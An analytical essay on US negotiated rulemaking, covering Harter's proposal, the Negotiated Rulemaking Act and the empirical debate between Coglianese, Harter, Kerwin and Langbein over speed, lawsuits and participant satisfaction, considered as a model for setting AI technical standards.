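# Negotiated Rulemaking (Reg-Neg) as a Model for Setting Technical AI Standards

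## How negotiated rulemaking works and why Harter proposed it

Negotiated rulemaking, or reg-neg, is a procedure in which a US federal agency and representatives of the interests a rule will affect try to agree on the rule's text before the agency proposes it to the public. Philip Harter, a Washington lawyer, designed it in 1982. Congress passed a statute for it in 1990, and agencies have used it on subjects as varied as pilots' rest hours, student loans and the energy efficiency of appliances. Reg-neg adds a step to the ordinary rulemaking process, so anyone who hopes to write binding AI standards with it has to start with that process.

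### Binding rules and voluntary standards

Agencies ordinarily make rules through notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, accepts comments from anyone, considers them, and publishes a final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The final rule binds the people it covers, provided it stays within the powers Congress gave the agency. The Act does not specify how an agency should arrive at its proposal or whom it should consult, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), so the affected parties may never discuss the matter with one another. The procedure also became more burdensome over time. Pedersen, Lubbers and Popper (2023), in *In Memory of Phil Harter*, trace the change to the 1970s, when Congress and the agencies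 turned to rulemaking for traffic safety, pollution and workplace health. Agencies now had to justify proposals and answer comments in detail, and gather everything into a record, which became the only basis on which a court would review the rule.

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or document something. A company can ignore one without breaking the law until a legislature or an agency makes it mandatory. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had a procedure in the 1970s that joined the two. It could contract with an outside organisation, the "offeror", to draft a safety standard with consumers, retailers and small businesses taking part. The draft had no legal force of its own: the commission could accept it, reject it or change it, and only then make it mandatory. Peter Schuck, in *Litigation, Bargaining, and Regulation*, reported that the programme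 drew heavy criticism while the commission sat back and gave offerors little guidance. Results got much better once its staff supplied analysis early and narrowed the list of hazards. (Schuck admitted that the standard in question, for Christmas tree lights, may not have been typical.)

Schuck, a Yale law professor and former federal health official, used the offeror programme to illustrate a larger proposal in a 1979 essay that was the forerunner of reg-neg. He argued that American regulation had copied the methods of the courtroom. Each side addresses the decision-maker and rarely the other side. Each asks for the most it thinks it might get, so nobody looks systematically at the many outcomes in between. The loser feels little commitment to the result and will often sue or stall. This works badly for what the legal theorist Lon Fuller called polycentric problems, where a decision-maker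 has to weigh many interdependent factors and no single criterion settles the answer. One of Schuck's examples was choosing a water quality standard.

Schuck's remedy was "structured bargaining". The agency would set policy limits, try to ensure that every legitimate interest could take part, let the parties bargain, and remain free to impose a different outcome. He rejected the tempting model of collective bargaining between employers and unions, because there Congress relies on the contest between the two sides to protect the public, whereas in most regulation it has given that job to the agency. He also acknowledged drawbacks to bargaining. Agreement gets harder as the number of parties grows, diffuse interests may lack the organisation to take part, and a bargain tends to reflect the power each party brought to it. He expected direct bargaining to play a modest part in regulation, and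 thought standard-setting seemed, at first sight, poorly suited to it.

### Harter's argument

Harter turned the idea into a working procedure. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small federal agency that studies how other agencies operate, commissioned a report from him, which he also published as a law review article, *Negotiating Regulations: A Cure for Malaise*. In June 1982 the Conference adopted a recommendation based on the report, *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations*. The Conference argued that rulemaking had turned the participants into adversaries who took extreme positions, withheld information and attacked the legitimacy of opposing views. They compiled larger factual records than anyone needed, which took time and money. Many treated the proceeding mainly as preparation for a later lawsuit, and many disliked the resulting policy.

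Bargaining should do better because it gives parties more reason to be candid. A company that tells an agency in a written comment that a requirement would cost it little gives the agency a reason to impose it. In a negotiation, the company can trade the same concession for something it cares about more. The parties therefore have a reason to rank the issues, disclose what they know and work on the details that would make a trade hold up. In a 1986 article, *The Role of Courts In Regulatory Negotiation*, Harter added that affected parties are better placed than an agency or a judge to tell which factors matter and how much evidence a factual question needs.

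Negotiated rulemaking does require the parties to listen. Pedersen and colleagues recount that during talks on emission standards for wood stoves, Harter took the industry's lawyer aside and told him that the environmental negotiator was "prepared to give you everything you need", if only he would stop talking. They also report that Harter expected faster and cheaper rules but thought the main benefits were a clearer view of the issues and more inventive solutions. This matters for judging his theory because its best-known critic, Cary Coglianese, tested it in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) on time and lawsuits, not on the benefits Harter considered most important.

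Harter also argued that a rule supported by the respective interests would have a political legitimacy that rules made in other ways "arguably lack" (1982, quoted in Schuck and Kochevar, *Reg Neg Redux*, 2014). This claim is harder to defend than the one about information, because agreement among negotiators gives a rule authority only to the extent that they represent the people who did not take part. Much of Harter's design therefore concerns who gets to negotiate.

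### The conditions for a negotiation

Harter proposed reg-neg for only some rules. In his 1986 article, he listed what a neutral "convenor" and the parties should consider before committing to negotiate. The issues must be ripe, because people cannot easily bargain over a problem they barely understand or can put off. A deadline helps because agreement requires hard choices, which negotiators postpone. Harter cited the former labour secretary John Dunlop, who had observed that unions and employers typically settle late on the last night, because no negotiator can go home early and claim to have got everything possible. In a rulemaking, the agency can set the deadline by promising to write the rule itself if the talks have not succeeded by a given date.

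The outcome must also be in real doubt. A party that can get what it wants alone has no reason to bargain, and Harter counted the agency among the parties. An agency may have the legal authority to issue a rule but lack the power to get it through. The Federal Aviation Administration had tried and failed several times to update its limits on pilots' flying hours before it became the first agency to try reg-neg, in 1983. No party should have to compromise on something fundamental to its existence, because nobody does. The rule should also raise several issues that the parties value differently. Harter thought this the most trivial of his requirements, since every shop sale depends on the customer and the owner valuing the goods and the money differently.

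Harter set a ceiling of roughly 15 to 25 distinct interests, each of which some individual could represent; the ACUS recommendation had suggested no more than 15 participants. He conceded that nobody could fully represent the wishes of all consumers, but he thought it fairly easy to find people to argue for their main concerns, such as safety or low cost. If too many parties wanted to take part, allies could form a caucus and share a seat.

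The recommendation contained two safeguards against domination by industry. First, no interest should hold more than a third of the seats. Second, the convenor should consider the risk that a consensus would raise prices, limit output or keep new firms out of the market, since companies that agree on a costly requirement may be agreeing to shut out competitors who cannot afford it. ACUS also recommended that the convenor consider holding the negotiation in a private standards body if that body already had a committee on the subject, with fair representation, a real test of consensus and the confidence of the affected interests. Congress did not write this option into the later statute, although it left agencies free to experiment.

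What a party will accept depends on what it can expect without a deal, which Roger Fisher and William Ury called its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement." Harter argued that the governing statute sets this fallback, and that courts protect weaker parties by enforcing it. For example, if unions and employers negotiating a workplace health rule agreed on weaker protection in return for higher wages, a court should strike the rule down because the occupational safety statute does not permit that trade. But Harter acknowledged that a party with a legal claim to a strong rule may sensibly settle for a moderate one now if another party has the power to delay the strong rule for years. Where Congress has written only vague instructions, courts have less to enforce, and the party that can wait longer has a large advantage.

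### From the finding of need to the committee

Agencies adopted the procedure quickly, but doubts about their legal authority to use it lingered until Congress passed the Negotiated Rulemaking Act in 1990. The Act was due to expire after six years, but Congress made it permanent in 1996. Agencies normally choose whether to negotiate a rule, though the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress has sometimes required negotiation on particular subjects, such as federal student aid.

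The first step under the amended text, *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* in the U.S. Code, is a finding by the head of the agency that negotiation is in the public interest. Section 563 obliges the agency head to consider whether:

1. there is a need for a rule;
2. the rule will significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests;
3. the agency has a reasonable chance of assembling a balanced committee whose members can represent those interests and will negotiate in good faith;
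4. the committee has a reasonable chance of reaching consensus within a fixed time;
5. the negotiation will not unreasonably delay the proposed rule or the final one;
6. the agency has the resources to support the committee and will commit them;
7. the agency will base its proposal on the committee's consensus as far as its legal obligations allow.

This list omits Harter's conditions on ripeness, room for trades, fundamental commitments, and whether one party can dominate. An agency could consider most of these under the fourth criterion, since a committee that cannot trade, or that has to fight over first principles, will probably not agree. Dominance is harder to cover this way, because a committee with one very strong member may agree readily. The closest protection is the word "balanced" in the third criterion, and the agency decides what counts as balance.

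To help with the finding, the agency may use a convener, a neutral person who identifies the people the rule would significantly affect, asks about their concerns, and reports on whether a committee is feasible. The agency must check that the convener has no financial or other interest that would compromise their impartiality, and must release the report to anyone who requests it.

If the agency decides to go ahead, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register and, where appropriate, in trade publications. The notice describes the scope of the rule, lists the affected interests and the people proposed to represent them, and sets a schedule with a target date for publishing the proposed rule. The public then has at least 30 days to comment and to apply for seats on the committee. Applicants must explain why the proposed representatives do not adequately represent them, show that they have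 authority to speak for the interest they name, and commit in writing to negotiate in good faith. The agency decides whom to admit. If the responses persuade it not to form a committee, it must publish its reasons.

A committee normally has no more than 25 members, though the agency head can add more if the committee needs them to function or to have a balanced membership. At least one member represents the agency and has the same rights and duties as the others but may not chair the meetings. A facilitator, whom the committee must approve by consensus, chairs them.

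Members pay their own expenses. The agency may cover reasonable travel, technical help and some compensation, but only if the member certifies a lack of adequate funds and the agency finds the member necessary for adequate representation of that interest. Because the statute makes this funding discretionary, a small advocacy group with a good claim to a seat has no right to the money it would need to take part, while the same costs are routine for a trade association.

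Reg-neg committees meet in public because they are covered by the general law on federal advisory committees, now chapter 10 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Its section *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires the agency to announce each meeting in advance, keep detailed minutes and open the committee's papers to inspection. Outsiders may attend, and may speak or file statements within reasonable rules. Closing any part of a meeting requires a written decision, with reasons, on grounds listed in the federal open-meetings law. In 1982 ACUS had asked for more latitude, including closed meetings whenever the participants judged that privacy would significantly improve the odds of agreement. By 1986 Harter was relaxed about openness because it had made talks only a bit harder at times and the parties could still hold private caucuses.

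### Consensus, and what the agency keeps

The Act defines consensus as the unanimous concurrence of the interests on the committee, unless the committee adopts another definition. An interest is multiple parties with a similar point of view or a similar stake, so one company can dissent without blocking the agreement if the industry as a whole concurs. Harter thought unanimity was critical to getting parties to negotiate, because nobody can be outvoted and each party "preserves whatever power it has". A weak party is reassured because it gains a veto. But the veto doesn't make the parties equal, and it is very useful to a party that is content with no rule at all.

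When the committee agrees, it sends the agency a report containing the proposed rule. If it doesn't reach full agreement, it may report any partial agreement, and any member may attach a separate statement. Early committees handled failure in different ways. Negotiators on flying hours left their remaining differences to the aviation agency, which wrote a rule within the range they could all accept. Negotiators on workplace exposure to benzene had treated their package as indivisible, so when the talks ended without a deal, no one was bound by any part of it.

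Notice and comment follows in every case, and the law does not oblige the agency to propose or issue the agreed text, according to the ACUS guide to the *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996). Student-loan servicers had tried to hold the Department of Education to an official's promise that it would follow the consensus unless it had compelling reasons to depart from it. Judge Richard Posner ruled the promise unenforceable, reasoning that if it bound the department, the public's later comments would be irrelevant. In a passage that Schuck and Kochevar quote, he added that such a promise "sounds like an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated".

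Harter called the decision a disappointment. Parties make painful concessions because they expect the deal to survive, but if its survival were guaranteed, the rest of the public could not influence the rule. The Act relies on the agency's interest in keeping its word. The agency has that interest because its representative sat through the talks and it will want parties to join future negotiations.

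Committee members can walk away too. A group of former asbestos manufacturers had a representative on the committee that negotiated a rule on asbestos in schools, but still sued the Environmental Protection Agency over the rule. Other members, including a teachers' union and several state attorneys general, joined the case to defend the rule, and the court upheld it in 1988. Harter had expected defections to be rare, because a defector puts a known bargain at risk, and the remaining parties to support the agreement if one occurred.

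Courts review a negotiated rule like any other. Section 570 of the Act bars them from giving it greater deference, which ruled out Harter's early suggestion that an agreement should bind everyone whose interest was represented on the committee. He had already withdrawn that suggestion in 1986, conceding that "interests" were too hard to pin down for that purpose. The same section bars lawsuits over an agency's decision to establish, assist or terminate a committee. It is less certain whether a group can challenge the finished rule on the ground that the committee was badly composed. A federal district court held in 2004 that section 570 blocks such a claim. The appeals court dismissed the case for another reason, and one of its judges, Harry Edwards, wrote separately that section 570 does not block it. A group whose interest the agency leaves off the committee can still comment on the proposal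 and challenge the final rule on ordinary grounds, but by then the committee's members have already reached their agreement.

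## What counts of time and lawsuits show

In the debates that led Congress to make the Negotiated Rulemaking Act permanent in 1996, members and witnesses repeatedly said that negotiation produced rules faster and kept them out of court. For the second claim, they relied on the statistic that opponents sued over roughly 80% of the rules issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Vice President Gore's National Performance Review reported in 1993 that the figure for negotiated rules was only 20%. Coglianese traced the 80% to speeches by a former head of the agency, William Ruckelshaus, and found no analysis behind it. The 20% came from an incomplete check of ten rules. His 1997 study replaced both numbers with counts from the Federal Register and court records.

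He found 67 negotiations that federal agencies had announced between 1983 and the end of 1996. Agencies had abandoned 13 and 19 were still pending, which left 35 final rules. Agencies issued about 47,600 final rules over the same period, so negotiation produced roughly 7 in every 10,000. The EPA issued 12 of the 35, more than any other agency, and his main comparisons use those 12.

### Time

Coglianese measured the time from an agency's published notice that it intended to form a committee to the publication of the final rule. The 35 rules took 835 days on average, with a median of 651. The Coast Guard took 179 days to settle when drawbridges over the Chicago River should open. The EPA took 2,528 days, nearly seven years, to issue its rule protecting farmworkers from pesticides. One party had walked out of those talks, and the committee had failed to reach full agreement.

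For comparison, Coglianese used a 1992 study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong of 150 of the EPA's more substantial rules. Those took 1,108 days on average, while four negotiated rules took 778. The National Performance Review based its claims about speed on this apparent saving of 11 months, although the medians (872 and 868 days) were practically the same. When Coglianese measured all 12 negotiated EPA rules, they averaged 1,013 days, which reduced the saving to about three months. He then added the three unfinished EPA negotiations, assuming for the sake of argument that the agency had completed them at the end of 1996. The average rose to 1,129 days, three weeks longer than the average for ordinary rules.

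The two studies started counting at different points. Kerwin and Furlong counted from the date in the EPA's internal files, so their figures include preparatory work done before any public notice. For the four rules that both studies measured, Coglianese's method gave 647 days and theirs gave 778. He therefore probably understated the length of negotiated rulemakings by about four months, which is more than the three-month saving he found.

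Elapsed days also don't measure how much work participants do. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, spent 30 full days on the wood stove negotiation and estimated that writing comments would have taken three. On this evidence, an agency that wants to set AI standards quickly has no good reason to expect negotiation to be faster, and it should expect the talks to take much more of everyone's time.

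### Lawsuits

From 1987 to 1991 the EPA issued 1,568 rules, leaving aside corrections and technical amendments, and faced 411 cases in the federal appeals courts, where opponents of most of its rules have to sue. That gives an overall rate of 26%. But the EPA would never negotiate its most routine rules, so Coglianese also looked at rules important enough for the agency's published regulatory agenda, limiting himself to those under the Clean Air Act and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which covers hazardous waste. Opponents had challenged 35% of these rules, compared with six of the 12 negotiated rules.

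| EPA rules | Challenged in court | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 411 cases, 1,568 rules | 26% |
| Significant air and hazardous waste rules, 1980–1991 | 77 of 220 | 35% |
| "Major" rules under the same two laws, 1983–1991 | number not given | 57% |
| Negotiated rules | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Negotiated rules classed as "major" | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Other negotiated rules | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |

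("Major" mostly means that a rule costs the economy more than $100 million a year.)

With only 12 negotiated rules, one lawsuit changes the litigation rate by more than eight percentage points. Five challenges would have made the rate 42%, and four would have made it 33%, slightly below the rate for significant ordinary rules. The finding that negotiated rules attract more litigation than comparable ones therefore depends on two lawsuits.

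Six of the 12 negotiated rules ended up in court, which is weak evidence that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If negotiation made no difference and each rule independently had a 35% chance of ending up in court, six or more would still do so about 21% of the time. At the EPA's overall rate of 26%, the chance falls to 6 or 7%, but that rate includes many rules too minor to negotiate. A standard 95% confidence interval around six out of 12 runs from 21% to 79%.

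The sample is much better evidence against the promise that negotiation prevents most legal challenges. If negotiation had cut the 35% rate in half, there would be only about a 1% chance of six or more challenges in 12 rules. Coglianese made the same argument without the arithmetic. He accepted that the sample was small, but thought the result was so far from advocates' predictions that it was reasonable to conclude the procedure had not met its goals.

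Coglianese's correction of the 80% figure is more secure than his findings about the 12 negotiated rules, because it rests on more than 1,500 rules. With a litigation rate of 26% or 35%, ordinary rulemaking leaves negotiation much less to fix. A 50% rate for negotiated rules would have looked like a success if the ordinary rate had been 80%. Coglianese thought agencies already managed most conflicts through individual meetings, public hearings and standing advisory committees, without asking anyone to sign an agreement. Despite his study, the Congressional Research Service still wrote in 2021 that a rule with consensus behind it may be less likely to face litigation.

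### How an agreement can cause a dispute

Coglianese thought that negotiation resolves some conflicts and adds others. An agency has to choose who sits on a committee, and anyone it leaves out has a grievance they would not have had under notice and comment. His best example is the EPA's rule on cleaner-burning gasoline. Car makers, oil companies, renewable fuel producers and environmental groups all had seats, and a trade publication called their deal "nearly litigation-proof". Tank truck companies, which had no seat, sued because the rule made them liable when the fuel they carried failed the standards. Venezuela and Brazil, also left out, persuaded the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners.

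The parties can also argue about the agreement itself. The oil industry's trade association complained that a later stage of limits on nitrogen oxides broke the gasoline deal. The deal had not mentioned that stage, and the EPA answered that it was therefore free to act. After a negotiation on drinking water, the Natural Resources Defense Council accused the water suppliers of retreating from limits they had accepted. The suppliers said they had accepted the limits only on condition that the EPA first produced adequate data.

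A company that gave ground on one clause to win another will also resent losing the second more than if it had sent in a comment that the agency ignored. Such losses are quite likely, because the White House, Congress and the public can all press for changes after the committee finishes its work. Both the Bush and Clinton administrations took a close interest in the gasoline rule, and the EPA later issued a companion rule favouring ethanol, which left the oil companies feeling betrayed.

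These examples make the explanation plausible, but they are not measurements. The tank truck companies might well have sued over an ordinary rule with the same liability clause. Coglianese wrote that his figures address whether negotiation prevents lawsuits and delay, and that whether it causes them is a separate question.

### Harter's reply and the rejoinder

In 1997, Harter called the findings of an early version of the study "meaningless", and he criticized it again in a longer article, *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). According to Coglianese's *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Harter objected in the longer article to how Coglianese measured duration and accused him of failing to appreciate differences in litigation. Harter also argued there that the results did not matter, because negotiated rules were demonstrably better than others. They had already argued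 over the details of the first two objections in 1997.

One dispute was over the date from which to measure how long a rulemaking took. Harter said that counting from Federal Register notices made reg-neg look slow, and pointed to rules that the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration had proposed in the ordinary way before they turned to negotiation. Counting from those early proposals would have been a serious error, but the objection fails because Coglianese counted from the later notices announcing a negotiation.

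Harter had a better case on which rules belong in the sample. Negotiators on leaks from chemical plant equipment finished their meetings in 1990, just before Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act. The EPA then folded their text into a much larger rule, which it did not issue until 1994. Harter argued that it was wrong to blame negotiation for that delay. A similar case could be made for excluding the farmworker rule, since its committee never reached full agreement. Without the farmworker rule, the mean time for the EPA's negotiated rules falls from 1,013 days to 876, and without the equipment leaks rule as well, it falls to 781. Even after adding back four months for the difference in how time was measured, the remaining negotiated rules took about half a year less than ordinary ones.

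Coglianese replied that Congress delays ordinary rules too, so removing delayed rules from only one side biases the comparison. He is right, but an average that shifts by nearly eight months when two rules are removed cannot show whether negotiation saves a few months or none. His use of unfinished rules has a similar weakness, since he added three slow negotiations to one side of the comparison and no unfinished rules to the other.

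Failed talks should be left out of a study of what happens once a committee has agreed and the agency has kept its text. But an agency deciding whether to negotiate should count them, because it cannot know beforehand whether the committee will agree. Coglianese's sample omits the 13 negotiations that agencies abandoned, so for that decision it makes reg-neg look better than it should. One of the 13, on nitrogen oxide emissions, ended in an ordinary EPA rule that drew a lawsuit.

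The dispute over lawsuits is also mostly about definitions. In 1996 Harter told Congress that nobody had ever gone to court over a negotiated rule that the agency issued intact. Coglianese answered that outsiders had sued over such rules. Three chemical trade associations without seats on the committee challenged a rule on wood furniture coatings because the negotiators had agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern". In the other five cases, including the suit over asbestos in schools, the challenges came from interests with seats on the committees.

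The six challenges differed greatly in seriousness. Most of the complaints about the equipment leaks rule concerned sections that nobody had negotiated, but some concerned the leaks section itself, including a requirement for compressors that the industry had overlooked during the talks. The water suppliers had only 45 days to sue over a rule on collecting drinking water data. They filed a petition and dropped it a few months later, after discussions with the EPA. Without these two cases, the rate is four in 12, about the same as for significant ordinary rules. However, the 35% for ordinary rules also counts every petition, including trivial ones, so removing similar cases would lower it too.

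Judges decided disputes over two of the 12 negotiated rules. They upheld the asbestos rule, and they upheld a rule on injecting hazardous waste underground except for its standards on salt domes, mines and caves. These two cases were a third of the lawsuits over negotiated rules. Judges decided 29% of all challenges to EPA rules in the federal appeals court in Washington from 1979 to 1990, so lawsuits over negotiated rules do not seem to have been less serious than usual.

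In his 2001 rejoinder, Coglianese wrote that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research and offered no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better. *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (Coglianese 2002) repeated his findings that negotiated rules take as long as others and that opponents challenge them more often. The records show that the 80% figure was wrong, that consensus does not protect a rule from lawsuits, and that the 11-month saving came from four unusually quick rules. Opponents did challenge the 12 negotiated rules he counted more often, but 12 rules are too few to support a general claim about the procedure.

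### Selection and quality

All these comparisons are limited because agencies choose which rules to negotiate. Measuring the effect of negotiation on a rule would require knowing what would have happened to the same rule without it. Coglianese explained in 2002 that a controlled laboratory experiment would be ideal but is impossible in administrative law. The next best method is to assign cases at random, so that other influences even out on average, but administrative law seldom allows that. Researchers therefore have to compare negotiated rules with conventional ones that also differ in other ways.

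In his 1997 study he argued that reg-neg looked better than it was because of which rules agencies chose to negotiate. The law and the EPA's own guidelines favour negotiation for rules with few parties, a deadline and no clash of fundamental values. An internal EPA report said the agency had used it for "second-tier" rules, which carry out a programme someone else has designed. The EPA's most expensive rules were not heavily overrepresented among those it negotiated either. A third of the negotiated rules were "major", compared with 29% of the 51 rules classed as major or significant in Kerwin and Furlong's study. If agencies picked the easy rules and half still ended up in court, reg-neg's record looks worse.

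That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a rule that is easy to negotiate may still be likely to end up in court. One of the EPA's criteria was that the parties would probably see negotiation as an alternative to litigation, which fits a rule that somebody is already thinking of suing over. A committee also needs organised interests that disagree, which many ordinary rules lack. Coglianese found that industry and environmental groups had both commented on only 53% of 36 significant hazardous waste rules. He credited the EPA with avoiding conflict over the rest, but perhaps there was little conflict to avoid. In that case the 35% rate is too low a benchmark for negotiated rules. Twelve rules are too few to show which bias is larger.

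Even a perfect comparison of speed and lawsuits would not show whether the rules were good. Coglianese acknowledged that a petition does not make a rulemaking a failure, and he chose his two measures because advocates had promised results on them. A lack of lawsuits can mean that a rule is sound, or that everyone who could afford a lawyer got what they wanted. If AI companies were content with a negotiated standard, there would probably be few lawsuits over it, whether or not it protected anyone else. The gasoline rule shows how much the two measures can miss. Its challengers complained about confidential data, their own baselines, an inconsistency between two models and who was liable for bad fuel. None of their petitions was about groundwater contamination, but the chemical that refiners added to meet the standard, a possible carcinogen, later turned up in groundwater.

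## What participants and individual cases show

Harter expected the main gains from negotiation to be better information and better rules, but counting days and lawsuits does not measure either. Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein looked for these gains by interviewing people who had taken part in EPA rulemakings. ACUS paid for the first phase of the study and the EPA paid for the second. In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2000) brought the results together and concluded that agencies should negotiate more often.

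### The Kerwin and Langbein interviews

In the first phase, Kerwin and Langbein interviewed 101 participants in eight negotiated rulemakings from the 1980s. They asked open questions about the talks, then asked for ratings of the rule and the process on a scale from -5 ("could not be worse") to +5 ("could not be better"). In the second phase, they put the same questions to 51 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings, chosen to match the negotiated rules in date, statute, subject, complexity, depth of disagreement and impact. They then compared the two sets of answers, so no respondent had to say which procedure was better.

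| Average rating, -5 to +5 | Ordinary rules | Negotiated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking process overall | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Quality of the scientific analysis | -0.4 | 1.6 |
| Use of appropriate technology | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Economic efficiency of the rule | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benefits to the respondent's organisation | -0.1 | 2.0 |
| Respondent's own ability to comply | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| EPA's ability to implement the rule | 0.9 | 1.6 |

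Chance could explain the gap in the last row, but probably not the others. The averages slightly overstate negotiation's advantage, because EPA officials were among the respondents for the negotiated rules but not for the ordinary ones. In a regression that adjusted for each respondent's affiliation, the benefits to their organisation, the rule's complexity and several other factors, negotiation still added 2.5 points to the overall rating.

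That estimate is less reliable than it looks because people who worked on the same rule share its history, so the comparison depends more on the 14 rules than on the 152 people. The matching on complexity also seems to have failed. Kerwin and Langbein scored complexity by the number of issues and opposing sides respondents could name, and the negotiated rules averaged 4.1 against 2.5 for the ordinary ones. With so little overlap between the groups, a regression on 14 rules cannot reliably separate the effect of negotiation from the effect of a rule's complexity.

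When participants were asked what they had learned, 19% of the answers about ordinary rulemakings were "nothing", compared with none of the answers about negotiations. Participants in negotiations most often said they had learned from one another, while those in ordinary rulemakings mostly named the EPA. Harter's theory predicts this, because a company that has to trade with an environmental group has to find out what the group wants.

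But the evidence only partly supports his claim that bargaining makes parties candid. About half the respondents in each group said they had lacked information they needed (46% for negotiated rules and 53% for ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance). When Kerwin and Langbein asked participants in negotiations why information was missing, 31% of the answers were that somebody had it and did not share it. Business respondents often reported having all the information they needed, but no environmental respondent did.

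### Who paid and who had influence

Participants in negotiated rulemakings spent 26% of their available resources on the rule, compared with 14% for ordinary rules. Environmental groups put their share at 50% and state governments at 12%. Large companies spent an average of $432,000 on research and information, and states spent $2,260. The samples were too small for these differences between groups to be statistically significant. Freeman and Langbein wrote that negotiation was no more costly than ordinary rulemaking, which is roughly right for money and hours if the EPA's own staff time is excluded, but wrong for the burden on each organisation. Most participants in both procedures still thought the benefits had outweighed the costs.

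Environmental groups were more likely than businesses to find the decision to join difficult (42% versus 23%). Some small groups would have preferred an ordinary rulemaking but feared the consequences of staying out of the negotiation. Among participants, 41% of those from environmental groups and 33% of those from small businesses thought they had had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business participants.

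Freeman and Langbein were not very worried by this, because they found similar disparities in ordinary rulemaking. Some party had too much influence according to 48% of respondents for negotiated rules and 44% for ordinary ones, and they most often named business and the EPA. However, only 39 people answered that question about ordinary rules, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (Langbein, 2002), a later study of the same agency, also found inequality in both procedures, but reported that the outcomes of negotiated rules may be more unequal.

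The interviews also suggest that open meetings give outsiders a limited view of a negotiation. More than nine in ten participants said some or all of what they settled in informal conversations ended up in the rule. Fewer than one in ten objected to these private conversations, although one respondent believed that the EPA and the major interests had fixed the outcome before the formal talks began.

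### What satisfaction can prove

In *Is Satisfaction Success?* (2003), which Schuck and Kochevar quote, Coglianese objected that a process can satisfy every participant and still produce policy that serves the wider public badly. He also suspected that some of this satisfaction came from cognitive dissonance, because people who have given months to a negotiation will want to believe it was worthwhile.

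Freeman and Langbein replied that participants were willing to criticise the process, since 95% named something they disliked. They also argued that the psychological cause hardly matters, because if participants accept a rule more readily after negotiating it, the rule has gained legitimacy in their eyes. This is a fair answer if the goal is acceptance, but it does not work for the ratings of scientific quality or economic efficiency. Those ratings are used as evidence about something other than the participants' own attitudes, and bias would make that evidence worse.

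The interviews are good evidence that participants liked negotiating and thought they had learned from it, but they cannot show whether the rules cut pollution or who else bore the costs. Participants reported that negotiated rules brought their own organisations larger net benefits than conventional rules did. This could mean that the talks found solutions that left everyone better off, or that the negotiators moved costs onto people outside the room. Freeman and Langbein knew of no study that had asked outsiders, and no one had compared how well companies complied with negotiated and conventional rules. They recommended making that comparison and running an experiment that would assign rules to the two procedures at random.

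### Woodstoves and the agency's duty

The legal scholar William Funk thought reg-neg could satisfy every participant and still be improper. His main example was the EPA's emission standards for woodstoves, negotiated in the 1980s, which he discussed in *When Smoke Gets in Your Eyes* (1987) and again in *Bargaining Toward the New Millennium* (1997). He called the rule's preamble, where an agency explains its reasons for a rule, "a fictional narrative" because it presented provisions that the parties had bargained for as the products of the EPA's own reasoning. The agency and others had supplied data and scientific analysis, but according to Funk, the negotiators used them as bargaining chips.

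Funk accepted that the procedure was within the letter of the law but objected that it changes the law's purpose. Congress gives an agency a task, and the agency is supposed to work out from the evidence how best to carry it out. In a negotiation, the statute only limits what the parties may agree to, and the agency becomes one participant among many. The rule is then justified by the parties' agreement.

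Schuck and Kochevar think this objection is "wide of the mark". A negotiated rule still goes through public comment and can be challenged in court, so if those safeguards work for ordinary rules, they should also catch a bad negotiated one. They also think Funk idealises ordinary rulemaking. Agencies already bargain with interest groups and then write technical justifications for the result, and reg-neg at least lets the public see who the influential parties are.

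Their second argument is the better one. Funk has to show that negotiation makes the problem worse, and one fictional preamble is not enough without a comparison to the preambles of ordinary rules. Their argument about safeguards is weaker because a court examines the agency's stated reasons and the record behind them, so a well-written fiction may survive review. Comments are also a less effective check when the best-informed critics sat on the committee and agreed to the text. Freeman and Langbein found that negotiated rules drew less varied and less critical comments than ordinary ones. They took this as a sign of satisfaction, but it also means that the agency hears fewer objections.

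How much Funk's objection matters depends on the question the committee is settling. Parties can reasonably compromise over how strict an emission limit should be or when it should take effect, because those choices involve costs and values, but compromise cannot make a smoke test accurate. Kerwin and Langbein's respondents reported that the committees settled almost four in five issues by bargaining or by looking at the data, but that figure combines two methods that Funk wanted to keep separate.

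### Health data security

A security rule for health data is the most encouraging case for people who want industry experts to help write technical requirements. The rule, which Congress called for in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), covers administrative, physical and technical protections for patients' information. Thaw (2014) argues in *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* that industry representatives had real power over the rule's content and used it to secure strong requirements, even though their own organisations would bear higher costs.

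The recommendations for the HIPAA security rule came from a standing advisory body, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, under a procedure set out in HIPAA itself, rather than from a negotiated rulemaking. Congress clearly knew reg-neg was an option, because the same statute ordered a negotiated rulemaking on a different subject, an exception to the penalties for medical kickbacks. Thaw presents the security rule as an alternative to reg-neg, which he thinks private interests can take over too easily.

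He attributes the result to three features of the process:

- Congress required the government to adopt the recommendations of a committee that combined private interests with less partial experts.
- The committee worked under looser procedural rules, which made it harder for any member to capture it from within.
- Members had reasons to take part other than the chance to advance their employers' interests.

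Thaw is concerned with what he calls procedural capture, where a party gets its way by threatening to delay or break up the proceedings. Requiring unanimity lets every interest on a reg-neg committee make that threat. Committees can weaken the threat by defining consensus more loosely. For example, a Department of Transportation committee on accessible aircraft lavatories counted a proposal as agreed if it drew no more than two negative votes in each issue area, according to the Congressional Research Service.

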